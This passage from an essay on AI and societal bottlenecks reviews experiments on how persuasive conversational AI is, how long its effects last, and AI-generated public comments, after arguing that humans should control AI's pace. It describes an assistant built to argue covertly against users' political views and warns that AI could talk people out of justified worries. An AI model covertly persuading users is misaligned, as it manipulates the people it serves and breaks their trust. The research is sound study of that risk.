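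That calculation assumes that the delay reduces the risk. It might not if reviewers lack the expertise to find problems, or if one country's restraint lets a less careful one take the lead. Those are reasons to design the limit well and seek agreement between countries, but human control may still have value of its own. A person might reasonably want elected governments to decide how fast AI develops even if an AI system would choose a better speed, just as most people would not replace elections with a wise ruler.

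Requiring a person to approve every experiment would greatly slow research and exhaust the reviewers. The delay would be much smaller if human approval were required only before a company trains a much more capable system or gives its agents new powers. People could also delegate routine checks to AI and keep the authority to stop the process. Replacing the person who holds that authority with AI would remove the delay, but also the control that the rule exists to protect.

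## Experiments on whether AI can persuade people

A rule that keeps people in charge of AI lasts only as long as enough people support it, and AI might be able to change their minds. At a dinner in 2026, Teslo argued that better technology is often not enough. Builders have known how to make better homes for decades, yet housing costs more than ever because building it takes political will. An employee of an AI company replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters on some benchmarks, in effect suggesting that AI could create the political will too.

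The argument has four premises:

1. The obstacle rests on what people believe.
2. AI can change those beliefs.
3. The change lasts long enough to matter.
4. Institutions act differently once people's beliefs have changed.

Only some obstacles depend on mistaken beliefs. Homeowners who oppose new flats may correctly believe that scarcity keeps up the value of their own homes, and an honest argument would not remove that motive. Persuasion could help more when people are mistaken about a danger or distrust someone who is reliable.

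### What AI can do in a short conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model, typically for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the position the model argued for than a control group did. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at first.

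Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to argue with information raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the models that made the most claims also made more false ones. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have helped, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

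Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, so at that rate ten more points would take over a million times as much compute. Training methods mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. If hyperpersuasive AI arrives soon, it will probably come from better training methods.

The employee was right about debaters, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points.

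AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

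A smaller experiment seemed to show that personal information makes AI more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, its odds of winning more agreement were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 didn't have them, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

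The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this finding in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected figure still favours personalisation but falls just short of statistical significance. The much larger British experiments suggest any benefit is small.

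Chatbots seem to shift people's views less when the choice is between politicians they already know. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to one that supported her. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) notes that even these shifts exceed the average effect of political advertising.

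### What remains after months

Most of these effects fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked people who had talked to AI or human persuaders to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. The table compares the results with those of other experiments.

| What AI tried to change | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Policy views (2025 experiments) | About 9 points on average | 36–42% after one month |
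| Support for a presidential candidate | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
| Policy views (2026 experiments) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |

The human persuaders' effect on policy views had become undetectable by then, so AI's arguments lasted at least as well as people's.

AI can change some beliefs more durably than others. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A conspiracy theory makes specific factual claims that evidence can refute, which is less true of a view about how high taxes should be. A mistaken fear about a technology may be more like a conspiracy theory in this respect.

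How long a change of opinion has to last depends on the decision. If a campaign persuades voters the day before a referendum, the effect only has to last until they vote, though the resulting law may stand for decades. The effort to have regulators accept bone density as evidence in osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Supporters of a reform that slow would have to keep persuading people, including officials who started partway through.

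### From opinions to actions

People sometimes act on what AI tells them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

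Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how much it increased petition signing. Using information to argue was among the best ways to change people's views but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

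This finding weakens the argument that AI will remove opposition. If AI is good at getting people to act on views they already hold, it can also get opponents of a data centre to attend a hearing. But signing a petition is easy, and the experiments do not show that AI could get people to do something that takes a lot of time or money.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid participants to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever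 the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used a normal assistant throughout. A third used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. Open conversations with one voter in twenty would therefore have about the same immediate effect as eight weeks of hidden arguments aimed at every voter.

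The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest, so a lack of openings was not the only problem. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

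Timing also exaggerates the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hidden argument in the day before the final survey, the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as in the 2026 British experiments, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after ten months.

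A company could make its assistant argue more forcefully or train it specifically to persuade, but users noticed even this restrained attempt. They were slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The results suggest that people's attention limits persuasion more than the AI's skill does. AI can hold millions of conversations at once, but each requires a person willing to spend ten minutes on the subject.

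### From a changed opinion to a changed decision

A survey answer changes as soon as one person changes their mind. Other decisions involve more people and more steps.

| Decision | Whom AI would have to persuade | What could still prevent the change |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a data centre | Most of a council, and often its voters | A lawsuit, a state moratorium or a missing power connection |
| Approving a drug on less evidence | Officials and their scientific advisers | The law, the courts or a lack of trial data |
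| Buying an AI system | A manager, and whoever controls the budget | Liability, an existing contract or staff who do not use it |

These people also hear from others. A council member who talks to an AI system in the morning may meet angry residents in the evening. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact with voters in American elections. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in general elections. Persuasion worked better when campaigns reached voters long before election day, but those effects faded. In the large British experiments, each conversation had only one persuader, and no rival campaigner argued the other side.

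Legal procedure can stop a change even when the people in charge want it. In 1981 the Reagan administration's road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983 because the agency had not given adequate reasons. AI could help an agency write better reasons, but the agency would still need evidence to support them.

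Requiring several approvals in a row also favours a project's opponents, because they can concentrate on the weakest step while the developer has to succeed at every one. Suppose a data centre needs four approvals and has an independent 80% chance of getting each, which makes its overall chance 41%. If AI helps the developer raise three of those chances to 90% but helps opponents cut the fourth to 40%, the overall chance falls to 29%.

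Decisions don't always follow opinions, so a developer can also get its site without first winning over the local board. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction followed.

### Field evidence from public consultations

The clearest cases outside experiments involve messages to officials. In the best-known case, more than 20,000 comments helped to defeat rules that would have encouraged people in the Los Angeles area to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. The comments were sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns, and the area's air quality regulator rejected the rules by seven votes to five in June 2025. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the regulator contacted 172 of the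 supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments.

CiviClick's chief executive denies that it used AI in this campaign, and nobody has shown that the comments changed the result. The consultant who hired the company said they made a "massive difference", but he had a reason to advertise his success. The comments could have affected the result by changing what board members thought the public wanted, without changing anyone's opinion of gas heaters.

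AI makes this kind of pressure cheaper. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* describes Objector, a British service that charges £45 to write a detailed objection to a planning application within minutes. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian, quotes a caseworker for Britain's Labour Party who says that half the emails it receives involve AI in some way. Such tools may help residents who have a good case but no lawyer. But officials have to read far more, which lengthens the delays that persuasive AI was supposed to remove.

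Officials may respond by trusting all comments less. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes a campaigner's warning that AI comments make genuine ones less credible, while stricter identity checks discourage people from taking part. A California bill would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, similarly expects AI to do more harm by eroding trust in institutions than by swinging elections.

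### Whether obvious persuasion backfires

People might resist AI more once they know that someone is using it to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues found that participants' opinions tended to harden in every condition except debates against GPT-4 when it had their personal details. But participants were assigned a side, so they may have convinced themselves by arguing for it.

Other results suggest that knowing an AI is trying to persuade them does little to protect people. Participants in the presidential experiment knew, according to Nature Asia, that the AI would try to persuade them, but their views still shifted. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation was the approach that worked, even though people readily recognised it as an attempt at persuasion.

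Such experiments reveal little about persuaders with an obvious interest in the result. A resident has good reason to discount what a developer's chatbot says about the developer's own data centre. If the developer tried to persuade residents covertly and they found out, the result could be worse for the developer, since secrecy is already one of the main reasons residents distrust such projects.

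### Changing minds compared with removing physical limits

Psychological bottlenecks can be quicker to ease than physical ones, because a belief can change in ten minutes, while an electrical transformer for a data centre can take three or four years to arrive. But spending money on physical bottlenecks has more predictable results. A company that pays for a power station usually gets one, and it still works the following year, whereas the effect of paid persuasion fades and the campaign may prompt opponents to spend more as well.

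Experience can change minds more durably than argument. In a seven-month trial in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre. About a third of residents supported the charge just before the trial. Traffic then fell by about a fifth, and residents narrowly voted to keep the charge. By 2011 about two thirds supported it. Politicians had to start the trial against public opinion, and it won support because the benefits were real and easy to see. Utah's small trials of AI prescriptions could build support in the same way, or lose it if patients are harmed.

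Persuasive AI could remove correct objections as well as mistaken ones. In the 2026 British experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI system could talk residents out of a justified worry about their water supply as easily as out of a false rumour. The project would start sooner, but the water shortage would still happen, and residents who discovered the deception would have good reason to oppose the next project.
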